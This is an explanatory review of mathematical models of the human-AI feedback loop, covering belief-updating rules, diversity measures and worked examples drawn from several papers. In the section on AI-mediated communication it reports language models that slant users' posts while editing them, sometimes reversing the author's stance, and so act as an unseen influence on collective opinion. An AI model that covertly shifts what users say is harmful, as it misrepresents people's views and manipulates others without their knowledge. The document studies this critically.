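# How Predictions of Human-AI Co-evolution Depend on the Assumed Rule of Belief Updating

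## Setting up a model of the human-AI loop

Human-AI co-evolution is the process by which people and AI systems keep changing each other. Companies train AI systems on what people write, choose and rate. The systems then influence what people think and say, which changes the data for the next round of training. This cycle is the human-AI loop. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) argued that co-evolution should be its own field of study. Their main examples were recommender systems, which pick posts, products and driving routes for users of large online platforms. The same cycle occurs with chatbots, which learn from human text and ratings and then answer people's questions.

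The long-run effects of the loop are hard to observe because they may take decades and affect most of a society at once. Researchers therefore model a population and an AI with small sets of equations or computer simulations, which they run for many rounds. In some models, everyone ends up with the same opinion. In others, the population splits into camps, settles into lasting disagreement, or fixes on a false belief that no evidence can shift. Nearly all the models assume a formula, called the updating rule, for how a person's view changes after seeing what others or an AI say, and the prediction often follows from this rule.

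### People, an AI and retraining

The simplest models represent each person's opinion as a single number between 0 and 1, where 0 might stand for complete opposition to a policy and 1 for complete support. Answers on a five-point survey scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", convert easily into such numbers. *Opinion dynamics*, a 2026 review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, lists other formats, including yes-or-no answers, star ratings, party labels and positions on several issues at once. The format limits the choice of formula. For example, a formula that averages people's opinions can't be used with party labels.

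Models of factual questions often represent each person's belief as an estimate and a degree of confidence in it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which hypothesizes that the loop leads populations into entrenched false beliefs, measures confidence as precision, the reciprocal of the variance. Two people can then share an estimate of 0.3 but differ greatly in how readily they would give it up.

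The AI in most of these models is a pooling device. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, describe one in three lines, in which *x* is a person's view, *m* the pooled view and *a* the AI's output:

*m*(t) = α₁*x*₁(t) + α₂*x*₂(t) + … + αₙ*x*ₙ(t)

*a*(t+1) = ρ *a*(t) + (1 − ρ) *m*(t)

*x*ᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of the views in person *i*'s network) + βᵢ *a*(t)

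The weights α set how much each person's view counts in the training data. They add up to 1, and people who post a lot may count for more. ρ sets how slowly the AI changes. Each round, its output moves a tenth of the way to the current pooled view at ρ = 0.9, and nine tenths of the way at ρ = 0.1. βᵢ is the weight that person *i* puts on the AI rather than on the people around them.

All of these settings are hard for outsiders to determine. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain their recommenders. A "round" therefore has no known length in days or months, so a prediction that views converge within ten rounds cannot be converted into calendar time.

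Other designs change what the AI does. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every user a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards that average. This pull does not itself make users more alike. In the basic model, people whose circumstances differ grow alike through contact with their neighbours. An extension adds a second route, in which a developer builds the same values into every assistant. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a system that produces several candidate texts or images at a time. Users pick the one they like, the company retrains the system on the picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the system now tends to produce.

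*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis et al., 2026) keeps the AI fixed. The AI alters the messages people send each other, always with the same bias, and the bias in people's opinions grows as they pass the altered opinions on. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs between people, and the AI is not retrained.

### The updating rule is an assumption

Six rules cover most of what modellers have tried.

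- Simple averaging, also known as the DeGroot model, moves each person to a weighted average of the views they see.
- Anchored averaging, or the Friedkin-Johnsen model, does the same but keeps a fixed weight on the person's own first opinion.
- In Bayesian updating a person treats what they hear as evidence and revises a probability by Bayes' theorem, given an assumption about how the evidence came about.
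- Bounded confidence lets a view influence a person only if it lies within a set distance of their own.
- A person who follows identity-protective updating discounts or rejects information that threatens the standing of their group or their own place in it.
- Repulsion moves a person away from a view after exposure to it.

Watching people change their minds does not show which of these rules they follow, because the same change can fit several rules. Suppose someone with an opinion of 0.3 reads an AI's answer of 0.5 and moves to 0.34. Simple averaging with a weight of 0.2 on the AI gives that number. So does anchored averaging, since a person's first and current opinions are the same in the first round. Bayesian updating also gives 0.34 if the person takes the AI's evidence to be a quarter as precise as their own: (0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.34. So does bounded confidence, as long as the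 limit is at least 0.2. The four rules give different results only in other conditions, such as after many rounds or when the AI's answer is much farther from the person's opinion. Starnini and colleagues make the same point about movement towards and away from a message, which can look identical under mechanisms that rest on opposite reactions to it.

Experiments narrow the choice of updating rule but do not settle it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people in the United States, who guessed whether the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and then guessed again. Two non-Bayesian formulas fitted the aggregate data better than a flexible variant of Bayes' rule. The economists, however, treat all the formulas as curves to fit and say that a good fit does not identify a unique psychological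 mechanism. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) compares people's judgments of news stories with a strict Bayesian benchmark. Under that benchmark, everyone should have adopted the AI's prediction, but full agreement with the AI was rare.

The choice of updating rule matters because different rules can lead to different predictions. *Polarization on Social Media* finds that whether shielding users from foreign opinions raises or lowers polarization depends on how users are assumed to respond to those opinions. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, reviewed the literature from before chatbots and warned that "very subtle and seemingly innocent changes" in assumptions can have profound effects on predictions. They also found many models but few empirical tests of them. A rule that describes one setting well, such as small-group discussions, may fail in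 another, such as millions of people each consulting a chatbot alone.

### A contrast: a model with no individuals

One way around the problem is to leave out individual people. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tracks three quantities for society as a whole: human cognitive capacity *H*, the quality of the shared stock of data *Q*, and the capability of AI models *M*. Capacity falls as people hand a larger share of their thinking, *u*, to AI. Higher capacity improves the data, and better data improve the models, while AI-generated material degrades both the data and the models. The paper describes three regimes: joint growth, a fragile balance, and a decline in which *H* and *Q* fall and *M* settles at a level with little diversity.

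Wu and colleagues also report a critical value of *u* at which the healthy state loses its stability, but the printed equations do not support this. With *u* fixed and the simple links used in their simulations, the system is linear. It has one resting point for each value of *u* above zero, and that point is always stable. *M* does not appear in the equation for *H*, so the loop closes only if *u* depends on how capable the models are, and no equation makes it do so. The equations give only a smooth decline in all three quantities as dependence on AI rises. Wu and colleagues call their model conceptual and do not claim to have validated it quantitatively.

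A model of this kind has no belief-updating rule to replace. It also does not represent individual people, so it cannot show whether a population has converged on one view or split in two.

### The test case

Running all the rules on one small example makes them easier to compare. This report uses an invented example with round numbers that do not describe any real population.

A large population is split evenly among five opinions, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, and the variance (the average squared distance from 0.5) is 0.08. In each round, one AI reports the current average opinion, so its first report is 0.5. People then respond to the report according to the rule under study, and the AI takes the average again. Any rule that needs a weight on the AI uses 0.2.

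In the notation of Acemoglu and colleagues, every person has the same α, every β is 0.2 and ρ is zero, so the AI has no memory and retrains fully in every round. Their own analysis keeps ρ above zero. People have no contact with each other. Without the AI, nobody in the test case would ever change their mind, so any change comes from the loop.

The starting opinions in this simple case are symmetric around 0.5, so the average never moves under a rule that treats both ends of the scale alike, and the case cannot show a small early lead growing into dominance. It also has no true answer and no incoming evidence, so both must be added to study whether the population becomes wrong or ignores evidence.

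### Five different outcomes

Papers on the loop use several words for bad endings, and the words are not interchangeable.

Diversity loss is a fall in the spread of views or in the number of distinct views. It is the easiest outcome to produce, and also the easiest to detect, because comparing two snapshots of the population is enough.

Lock-in means that a belief or value is dominant and new evidence or argument no longer dislodges it. Qiu and colleagues define it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and call diversity loss "a weaker condition than complete lock-in". Detecting lock-in requires disturbing the population, for example with new evidence. If everyone in the test case settles at 0.5, but then moves to 0.7 within a few rounds after good evidence for 0.7 arrives, the population lost all its diversity without being locked in.

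Other papers use "lock-in" differently. Tomašev and colleagues use "value lock-in" for slow or failed adaptation, in which people's assistants hold them to values that suited earlier conditions. They call the loss of differences between groups "normative mode collapse", so a population can be locked in, in their sense, and still be as diverse as ever, with each person held to values from a different past. Wei and colleagues use "winner lock-in" for cases where an item with a large enough head start takes over the AI's entire output and its users' tastes. This describes how an item becomes dominant, but their model contains no contrary evidence, so it leaves open whether such evidence could undo the result.

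False consensus means that people agree on something wrong, so the term applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it with a "learning gap", the distance between the view everyone settles on and the best estimate that could be made from everyone's initial private information. If the five opinions in the test case were independent and equally reliable readings of some quantity, the best estimate would be 0.5, and a population that settled on 0.6 would have a gap of 0.1. Even with a gap of zero, the consensus can be wrong, because the pooled readings may be off. People in their model reach full agreement with or without the AI, so its results concern the accuracy of the consensus and have little bearing on diversity.

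Polarization here means a division into two opposed groups, with similar views within each group. Researchers agree on the extreme case, in which half the population sits at each end of the scale, but they agree on little about milder cases. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine meanings of the word in *Understanding Polarization* and do not claim that their list is complete. A population with three or more clusters usually counts as fragmented.

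A stable equilibrium is a state that the model does not leave by itself and to which it returns after a small disturbance. It is not necessarily a good state. It can be full agreement, two hostile camps, or a wide range of opinions. The number of equilibria often matters more. In the model of Wei and colleagues, retraining only on the outputs that users picked creates a separate equilibrium for each item, and the starting conditions help determine which one the system reaches. If the company mixes in enough reference data, meaning real data from outside the loop, the system reaches a single equilibrium from every starting point, so early accidents have no lasting effect.

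### Measuring diversity

Four measures of opinion diversity are in common use. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, its maximum is 0.25, reached when half the population is at each end. Range is the highest opinion minus the lowest. The third measure is the number of distinct positions. Entropy also accounts for how evenly people are spread across those positions. If *p*ₖ is the share of people at position *k*, entropy in bits is −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, which is zero when everyone holds the same view.

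The table applies the measures to the starting point of the test case and to four populations made up for comparison.

| Population | Variance | Range | Distinct positions | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.32 |
| A fifth each at 0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 | 0.0032 | 0.16 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.00 |
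| 96% at 0.5, 2% each at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.0064 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When everyone moves close to the centre, as in the second row, variance falls by 96% but entropy doesn't change. When the population splits into two camps, variance doubles, although three of the five opinions have died out. Whether the split is a gain or a loss of diversity depends on the measure. Range is the crudest of the four measures because a few people at the edges are enough to keep it at its starting value, as in the fourth row. The plain count of positions has a similar weakness, which Starnini and colleagues address with an "effective number of opinions", 1 / Σ *p*ₖ². In the fourth row that number is 1.08, while the plain count is three.

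Counts and entropy also depend on what one treats as the same opinion. The second row has five positions if 0.46 and 0.50 count as different opinions. Sorting the same people into five bins of width 0.2 puts them all in the middle bin, so the count drops to one and the entropy to zero. Bramson and colleagues raise this problem for their own measure of coverage, the share of the opinion scale that somebody occupies, because moving or widening the bins can change the score even when no one's opinion changes. Variance and range need no bins, so they are safer when a rule brings opinions ever closer without making them equal.

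## Running the model with simple averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed simple averaging in 1974, and many models of social learning still start from it. The views that a person averages usually include their own. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* puts on person *j*, the rule is:

*x*ᵢ(t+1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(t) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(t) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(t)

Each person's weights add up to 1, and none is negative. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *The DeGroot Learning Model* that the weights also stay constant over time, so people never learn who is reliable. The rule tracks opinions but not confidence, so it can't represent people who grow more confident because they keep hearing their own views repeated back.

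### Why averaging ends in agreement

Simple averaging guarantees consensus under two conditions. First, each person's opinion must be able to reach everyone else, directly or through other people. Second, opinions must not cycle. For example, if two people start at 0.1 and 0.9 and each fully adopts the other's opinion at every step, they will swap opinions forever. When the first condition holds, one person who keeps some weight on their own current opinion is enough to prevent cycling.

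Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains intuitively why nothing else is needed for consensus. As long as people disagree, some of them must moderate their opinions within a limited number of rounds, so the highest opinion in the population keeps falling and the lowest keeps rising until they meet.

Everyone's opinions converge to an average of their first opinions, weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the attention that listener pays them, and people count as their own listeners. Suppose Ann puts 0.9 of her attention on her own view and 0.1 on Bob's, while Bob puts 0.7 on his own and 0.3 on Ann's. Ann's influence is then three times Bob's. If she starts at 0.2 and he at 0.6, they both end at 0.3.

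*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) lists long-run consensus as a key prediction of DeGroot learning. It is a prediction only in a weak sense, because the rule produces consensus in any connected population whose beliefs don't cycle, regardless of the subject or people's initial beliefs. But if people also keep even a small fixed weight on their own initial opinions, that is enough to leave lasting disagreement.

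### The test case under averaging

In the test case, each person gives a weight of 0.2 to the AI's report and 0.8 to their own opinion. The report stays at 0.5, so each round multiplies everyone's distance from 0.5 by 0.8 and the variance of opinions by 0.8² = 0.64.

| Round | Lowest and highest opinion | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.051 |
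| 5 | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.0086 |
| 10 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The range halves about every three rounds and tends to zero. Entropy stays at 2.32 bits, because the five groups never become exactly equal.

Suppose we remove the AI and each person instead gives the same 0.2 weight to the average view of the people they meet, who are a fair cross-section of the population. Every number in the table stays the same. A model with this rule produces full agreement with or without an AI, so it can't show that AI causes a loss of diversity of opinion. The exception is a population in which some people have contact with others only through the AI. The test case is an extreme example, since nobody in it talks to anyone else.

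### How fast, and where

An AI can still change how quickly people agree, even though the end state is the same. If people in the test case talk to each other and consult the AI, with a weight of 0.2 at each step, each round multiplies distances by 0.64 instead of 0.8. The range then halves in about 1.6 rounds instead of 3.1. If a round lasted a decade, this difference would matter a great deal to people alive today.

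An AI can also change the opinion people converge on. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) shows that a single bot with a fixed opinion brings everyone in a connected network to that opinion. If the AI in the test case always reports 0.9, the whole population drifts to 0.9. The range shrinks exactly as in the table, so a measure of diversity would not distinguish this AI from one that reports the true average.

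*Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that giving more weight to popular people may speed up agreement but make the consensus less accurate. It also cites earlier work by Golub and Jackson, in which homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, slows convergence.

### Two groups of unequal size

Acemoglu and colleagues model where the consensus settles. Each person receives only one piece of information, noisy but unbiased, at the start. The best possible estimate is therefore the plain average of all first opinions, and the learning gap is measured from that average.

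The main example has a majority "island" and a minority "island". The majority is π times the size of the minority, and two members of the same island are *h* times as likely to be linked as two members of different islands. Suppose π = 2, *h* = 5, and first opinions are 1 on the majority island and 0 on the minority island. The best estimate is 2/3, or 0.667.

Without an AI, people settle on 0.759, a gap of 0.092. The majority has too much influence because each member has 11 contacts for every 7 that a minority member has. Since the majority is also twice as large, it has 22/29 of the total influence.

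The model now includes an AI that everyone relies on with β = 0.2. Its first output pools people's opinions from before anyone has talked. After that, it follows the equation given earlier, in which ρ = 0.1 means fast updating and ρ = 0.9 means slow updating. The table shows the learning gap for two choices of training weights.

| Training weights | No AI | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
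|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares (2/3 majority, 1/3 minority) | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| Equal (1/2 each) | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.102 |

With population shares, slow updating is better. With equal weights the order reverses, and the slow AI is worse than no AI at all.

Their Theorem 1 explains the reversal. It gives the consensus directly, without running the rounds:

consensus = (α + *z*T) *x*(0) / (1 + sum of the entries of *z*), where *z* = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

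Here α is the row of training weights and T is the table of weights that people put on each other. B is a table with everyone's reliance β on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. If everyone has the same β, the formula can be expanded to show that the consensus is a weighted average of the pooled views *m*₀, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. The AI's first pooled view is *m*₀, and the later ones are those it would have computed after one, two or more rounds of conversation with no AI present. The weight on *m*₀ is β / (β + 1 − ρ), which is 18% for the fast AI and 67% for the slow one, and the later views share the rest.

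With population shares, *m*₀ is 0.667, exactly the best estimate. The pooled view rises to 0.701 after one round of conversation and continues towards 0.759 as the majority's extra influence takes effect. A slow AI helps because it preserves the view from before this rise. With equal weights, *m*₀ is 0.5, which is too low, and the slow AI preserves this error. The fast AI gives 82% of the weight to the later views. These also start too low, at 0.597 after one round, but they pass the best estimate in the third round, and their weighted average is about 0.694. This average is slightly too high, so it nearly cancels the error in the first view.

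Tilting the training data towards the minority can therefore help or hurt. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when reliance is low enough, weights that favour the minority improve accuracy only at intermediate segregation. The fast AI above shows the same pattern when the majority's training weight is 0.4. At *h* = 1.1, this weight raises the gap from 0.007 to 0.045, since there was little bias to correct. At *h* = 5, it halves the gap from 0.092 to 0.046. At *h* = 40, it overcorrects and raises the gap from 0.127 to 0.189.

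### The speed threshold

The paper's best-known result, Theorem 2, favours slow updating. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a developer can't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on the AI, so they look for training weights that beat the no-AI outcome across a whole set of environments. The set covers every combination of reliance between 0 and 1 on the two islands, and a range of *h* that starts above 2π and extends beyond 20π. For a majority twice the size of the minority, *h* runs from above 4 to beyond 40.

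According to the theorem, essentially no training weights work everywhere in the set if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, but an interval of weights does if it updates more slowly. The proof shows that the threshold is at ρ = 0.5 or higher.

The formulas in the proof also show which environments conflict. With π = 2, *h* = 40 and ρ = 0.1, if the majority almost ignores the AI, the AI improves accuracy only if the majority's training weight is below 0.10. If the majority relies on the AI almost completely and the minority almost ignores it, that weight has to be above 0.92, so no single weight works in both environments. At ρ = 0.9 the limits are 0.34 and 0.75, which still conflict. They meet only at about ρ = 0.98, so even the "slow" AI in the table is too fast by the theorem's standard.

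This problem does not arise in a single known society. Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix that, for any AI speed, some interval of training weights improves accuracy. In the example with *h* = 5, the fast AI helps over a wider range of weights than the slow AI. The fast AI helps if the majority's weight is between 0.28 and 0.76, and the slow AI helps only if it is between 0.51 and 0.76.

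The threshold also depends on the two groups relying on the AI to different degrees. If both rely on it equally, the paper's formulas make the consensus a weighted average of the no-AI consensus and the AI's first pooled view. If the training weights also equal the population shares, that first view equals the best estimate. The AI then reduces the gap at every retraining speed and every level of segregation, so there is no threshold. The impossibility result therefore comes from uneven reliance combined with strong segregation, not from fast retraining alone.

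A second assumption, that all the information arrives at the start, favours slow updating because an old pooled view never goes out of date. If the facts changed or people kept learning, an AI that kept its first view would also keep outdated information. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how often a company should retrain its AI.

### One AI or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones. They add a second topic and assume that each island has information about only one topic. Each local AI covers one topic and learns about it only from the informed island, whose people rely on that AI more than people elsewhere do. They prove that local AIs improve accuracy on both topics compared with no AI. Replacing them with one global AI, which uses the same training weights for both topics, reduces accuracy on at least one topic.

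This example uses π = 2, *h* = 5 and fast updating, with the correct answer on each topic set to 1. Without an AI, the gaps are 0.241 on the majority's topic and 0.759 on the minority's. If each island relies on its own AI with a weight of 0.2 and on the other island's with a weight of 0.1, the gaps fall to 0.163 and 0.545. With a global AI that has population-share weights and a reliance of 0.2, the gaps are 0.277 and 0.723.

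These gaps are large because people with no information about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others average that zero in as if it were an opinion. The consensus on a topic then equals the informed island's share of total influence. Under a global AI, the two islands' shares add up to 1, so the two gaps do too, and reducing one gap increases the other by the same amount. The local AIs avoid this trade-off because the model specifies in advance which island each one learns from. The comparison would be closer if uninformed people could stay silent, or if a global AI could weight people differently by topic, as a real developer might try to do.

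### When errors grow instead of averaging out

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, reach a more alarming conclusion from a model that also builds on DeGroot. They track how far people's beliefs and the AI's output are from the truth, and find that these distortions can grow without limit. Let *e* be the average distortion among people and *q* the distortion of the AI. Once differences between parts of the network have faded, the model reduces to two equations:

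*e*(t+1) = (1 − δ) [(1 − μ) *A* *e*(t) + μ (1 − κ) *q*(t)]

*q*(t+1) = γ *q*(t) + (1 − γ) *e*(t)

People get a share μ of their information from the AI and the rest from each other. Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of the distortion each round, and a regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's part. γ is the share of older data in retraining. *A* is an amplification factor for errors that pass between people. Bos and Bosi write it as α, but α already stands for training weights here.

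Without a filter (κ = 0), distortion dies out if

(1 − δ) [(1 − μ) *A* + μ] < 1

To see why, let *D* be the larger of the two distortions at some point. If the left-hand side is below 1, then after one round the distortion among people is at most *D* times the left-hand side, which is less than *D*. The AI's new distortion is an average of its old one and people's, so it soon falls as well. If the left-hand side is 1 or more and both distortions start at *D*, neither ever falls. The retraining mix γ does not appear in the condition, so it affects how fast distortion grows or shrinks but not which of the two happens. Homophily doesn't appear either, although it makes local errors last longer.

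Under plain averaging, *A* is 1. The bracket then equals 1, the left-hand side is 1 − δ, and distortion always dies out, however much people use AI. Growth requires

*A* > 1 + δ / [(1 − δ)(1 − μ)]

With δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, *A* has to exceed about 1.16, which means errors must grow by more than about 16% each time they pass between people, before any checking.

Averaging can't produce this growth. Bos and Bosi measure distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By this measure, a blend of several beliefs is never farther from the truth than the weighted average of their separate distances. Their derivation starts from plain averaging, and they add the amplification factor afterwards. They justify it by resharing, ranking algorithms and virality. Those mechanisms change who gets heard, but the attention weights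 already account for that. The collapse result depends on a further assumption, such as that people exaggerate what they pass on.

The same condition conflicts with one of Bos and Bosi's policy conclusions, that heavier AI use calls for stronger filtering where society would be stable without AI. Society without AI is stable when (1 − δ)*A* is below 1, and the system then stays stable at every level of AI use without filtering. Filtering is needed only when society is unstable without AI, and heavier AI use then reduces the amount needed. With δ = 0.1 and *A* = 1.2, the regulator has to remove 24% of the AI's distortion at μ = 0.2, about 10% at μ = 0.3 and nothing at μ = 0.5. Less filtering is needed with heavier use because the AI in these equations passes on society's average error without amplifying it, which dilutes the amplified errors that people get from each other.

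If the AI has a constant error of its own, people's distortion instead persists for as long as the AI remains wrong. With plain averaging, δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, it settles at 73% of the AI's distortion.

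## Adding attachment to one's first opinion

Anchored averaging, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced in 1990, adds one term to simple averaging:

*x*ᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × (weighted average of the views that person *i* sees)

Here λᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is person *i*'s attachment to their first opinion. The rule is simple averaging when λᵢ = 0, and when λᵢ = 1 the person never changes their opinion, like a member of a committed minority. Some papers use λ for the opposite quantity, a person's openness to others.

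### How one term preserves disagreement

Opinions still settle under this rule, but usually not on a single value. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the end state as *V* *x*(0), where

*V* = [I − (I − Λ)T]⁻¹ Λ

*T* is again the table of weights that people put on each other, and Λ is a table with everyone's λ on its diagonal. Each row of *V* adds up to 1, so each person ends at a weighted average of everybody's first opinions. Under anchored averaging these weights differ from person to person, unlike under simple averaging, where everyone ends up with the same weights and therefore agrees.

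Ann and Bob, who started at 0.2 and 0.6 in the earlier example, both ended at 0.3. If each of them now puts a weight of 0.1 on their first opinion and scales the other weights down so that the total is still 1, Ann ends at 0.28 and Bob at 0.37. More than a fifth of their original disagreement remains, even though the added weight is only a tenth, because they count their first opinions again in every round.

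Suppose each person in the test case puts a weight of 0.2 on the AI's report, 0.2 on their first opinion and 0.6 on their current opinion. Because the first two weights are equal, each person settles halfway between their first opinion and the AI's report of 0.5. The final opinions are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a quarter of the initial variance remains permanently. Putting half the weight on the first opinion and half on the AI's report gives the same final opinions in one round, because the weight on the current opinion affects only the speed.

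| Round | Range, simple averaging | Range, anchored averaging | Variance, simple averaging | Variance, anchored averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.0086 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.0009 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.00001 | 0.020 |

When people stay attached to their first opinions, an AI can change how much diversity survives, which it could not do in a connected population under simple averaging. Suppose people give a weight of 0.2 to their first opinion, 0.2 to the average view of a cross-section of other people, and the rest to their current opinion. Each person ends up half as far from 0.5 as they started. If they then shift 0.2 of the weight from their current opinion to the AI, they end up only a third as far from 0.5 as they started, and the final variance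 drops from 0.02 to 0.009.

Anchoring also limits how far people correct their opinions. If good evidence led the AI to report 0.7 from then on, the average opinion would rise to 0.6 and stop there, however often the AI repeated its report. This resistance to evidence comes from people's attachment to their first opinions, not from the loop, so counting it as lock-in caused by AI would be misleading.

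Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, note that a person's anchor may come from the media or another outside source. If people consult a chatbot before they have formed a view, its answer may become their anchor. The term that protects diversity in the test case would then also preserve the AI's influence.

### A language model that edits posts

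*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* combines anchored averaging with an AI that has a slant of its own, unlike the AI in the test case. Tsirtsis and colleagues first measured this slant in nine language models. They asked the models to improve Twitter posts, or to turn one-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

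Most models shifted the scores in a consistent direction on most topics. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Some edits reversed the author's position. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favour, and less than 1% went the other way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. Some reversals were due to sarcasm. For example, one model rewrote a mocking post with a "climate change hoax" hashtag as a sincere warning about melting ice. The main analysis excludes reversals, because users would be unlikely to share them, but there is still a slant in the remaining posts.

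The scores measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, so a clearer statement of the same opinion can get a more extreme score. Using posts from both sides cancels this effect only if the editing clarifies both sides equally.

The mathematical model represents the editor by a simple formula:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

A post that expresses opinion *x* reaches other people as *f*(*x*). The number *v* is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the author's own opinion that gets through. Putting *f* into the anchored rule gives:

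*x*ᵢ(t+1) = λ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)*m* × (weighted average of others' views) + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)*v*

The last term has the same form as the influence of a person who always holds opinion *v*, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor". With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, each user puts 30% of their weight on their first opinion, 56% on other people and 14% on the AI, without knowing that the AI influences them.

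If the average first opinion is *x̄*, editing everyone's first posts shifts the average expressed opinion by (1 − *m*)(*v* − *x̄*). This is the one-off bias. To find the long-run shift in what people believe, assume that everyone has the same λ and the same total influence on others. Averaging the equation over the population and solving for the resting point gives:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × one-off bias

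The fraction is the amplification factor. In the test case with *m* = 0.8, *v* = 0.9 and people who read a cross-section of edited posts instead of consulting an AI, the one-off bias is 0.08.

| Attachment λ | Amplification factor | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

With weak attachment, people adopt part of the slant and write new posts from their shifted opinions, and the AI shifts those posts again. Strong attachment undoes most of the shift before people pass it on. Amplification requires *m*(1 − λ) > λ, so it cannot occur at λ = 0.5 or above, whatever the editor does. A claim that social networks amplify AI bias therefore depends partly on an assumption about how attached people are to their first opinions.

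The AI editor does not affect the spread of opinions in this example. Everyone hears the same edited average, so the distances between people shrink to λ times their original size with or without the editor. At λ = 0.3, the final variance is 0.0072 in both cases.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of the Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits, and let only some users adopt the AI. When 60% of users adopted it, the long-run average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of the AI's slant. The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, though this is the top of the range and not a typical value. In the straight-line formula the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a factor of 8.9 would need λ of about 0.1 or less. This limit doesn't strictly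 apply to the simulations, because they use fitted curves and some users have more influence than others.

In one variant of the simulation, a person's attachment weakened as the views around them moved away from their first opinion. The more readily attachment weakened, the less the average opinion shifted towards the AI's slant. This reverses the main result, in which weaker attachment meant larger shifts, so the relationship between attachment and the size of the shift may depend on attachment staying constant.

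Platforms can influence *v* through design. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. They used 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most statements supported the post and 4% opposed it. The asymmetry was no longer statistically significant after they removed one instruction asking for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Like the test on editing, this one measured text and does not show how far readers changed their minds.

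### A platform that predicts each person's opinion

The editor in that model never retrains. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, combine anchored averaging with an AI that does. Each person has a fixed "innate" opinion, and each period has three steps:

1. The platform predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. The person moves to (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × prediction, where β is their susceptibility to the platform.
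2. People talk to their contacts under anchored averaging. The anchor is the opinion they held after step 1.
3. The platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains on them.

The process settles when retraining no longer changes the predictions. This state is called "performatively stable" because the predictions help to produce the opinions they predict.

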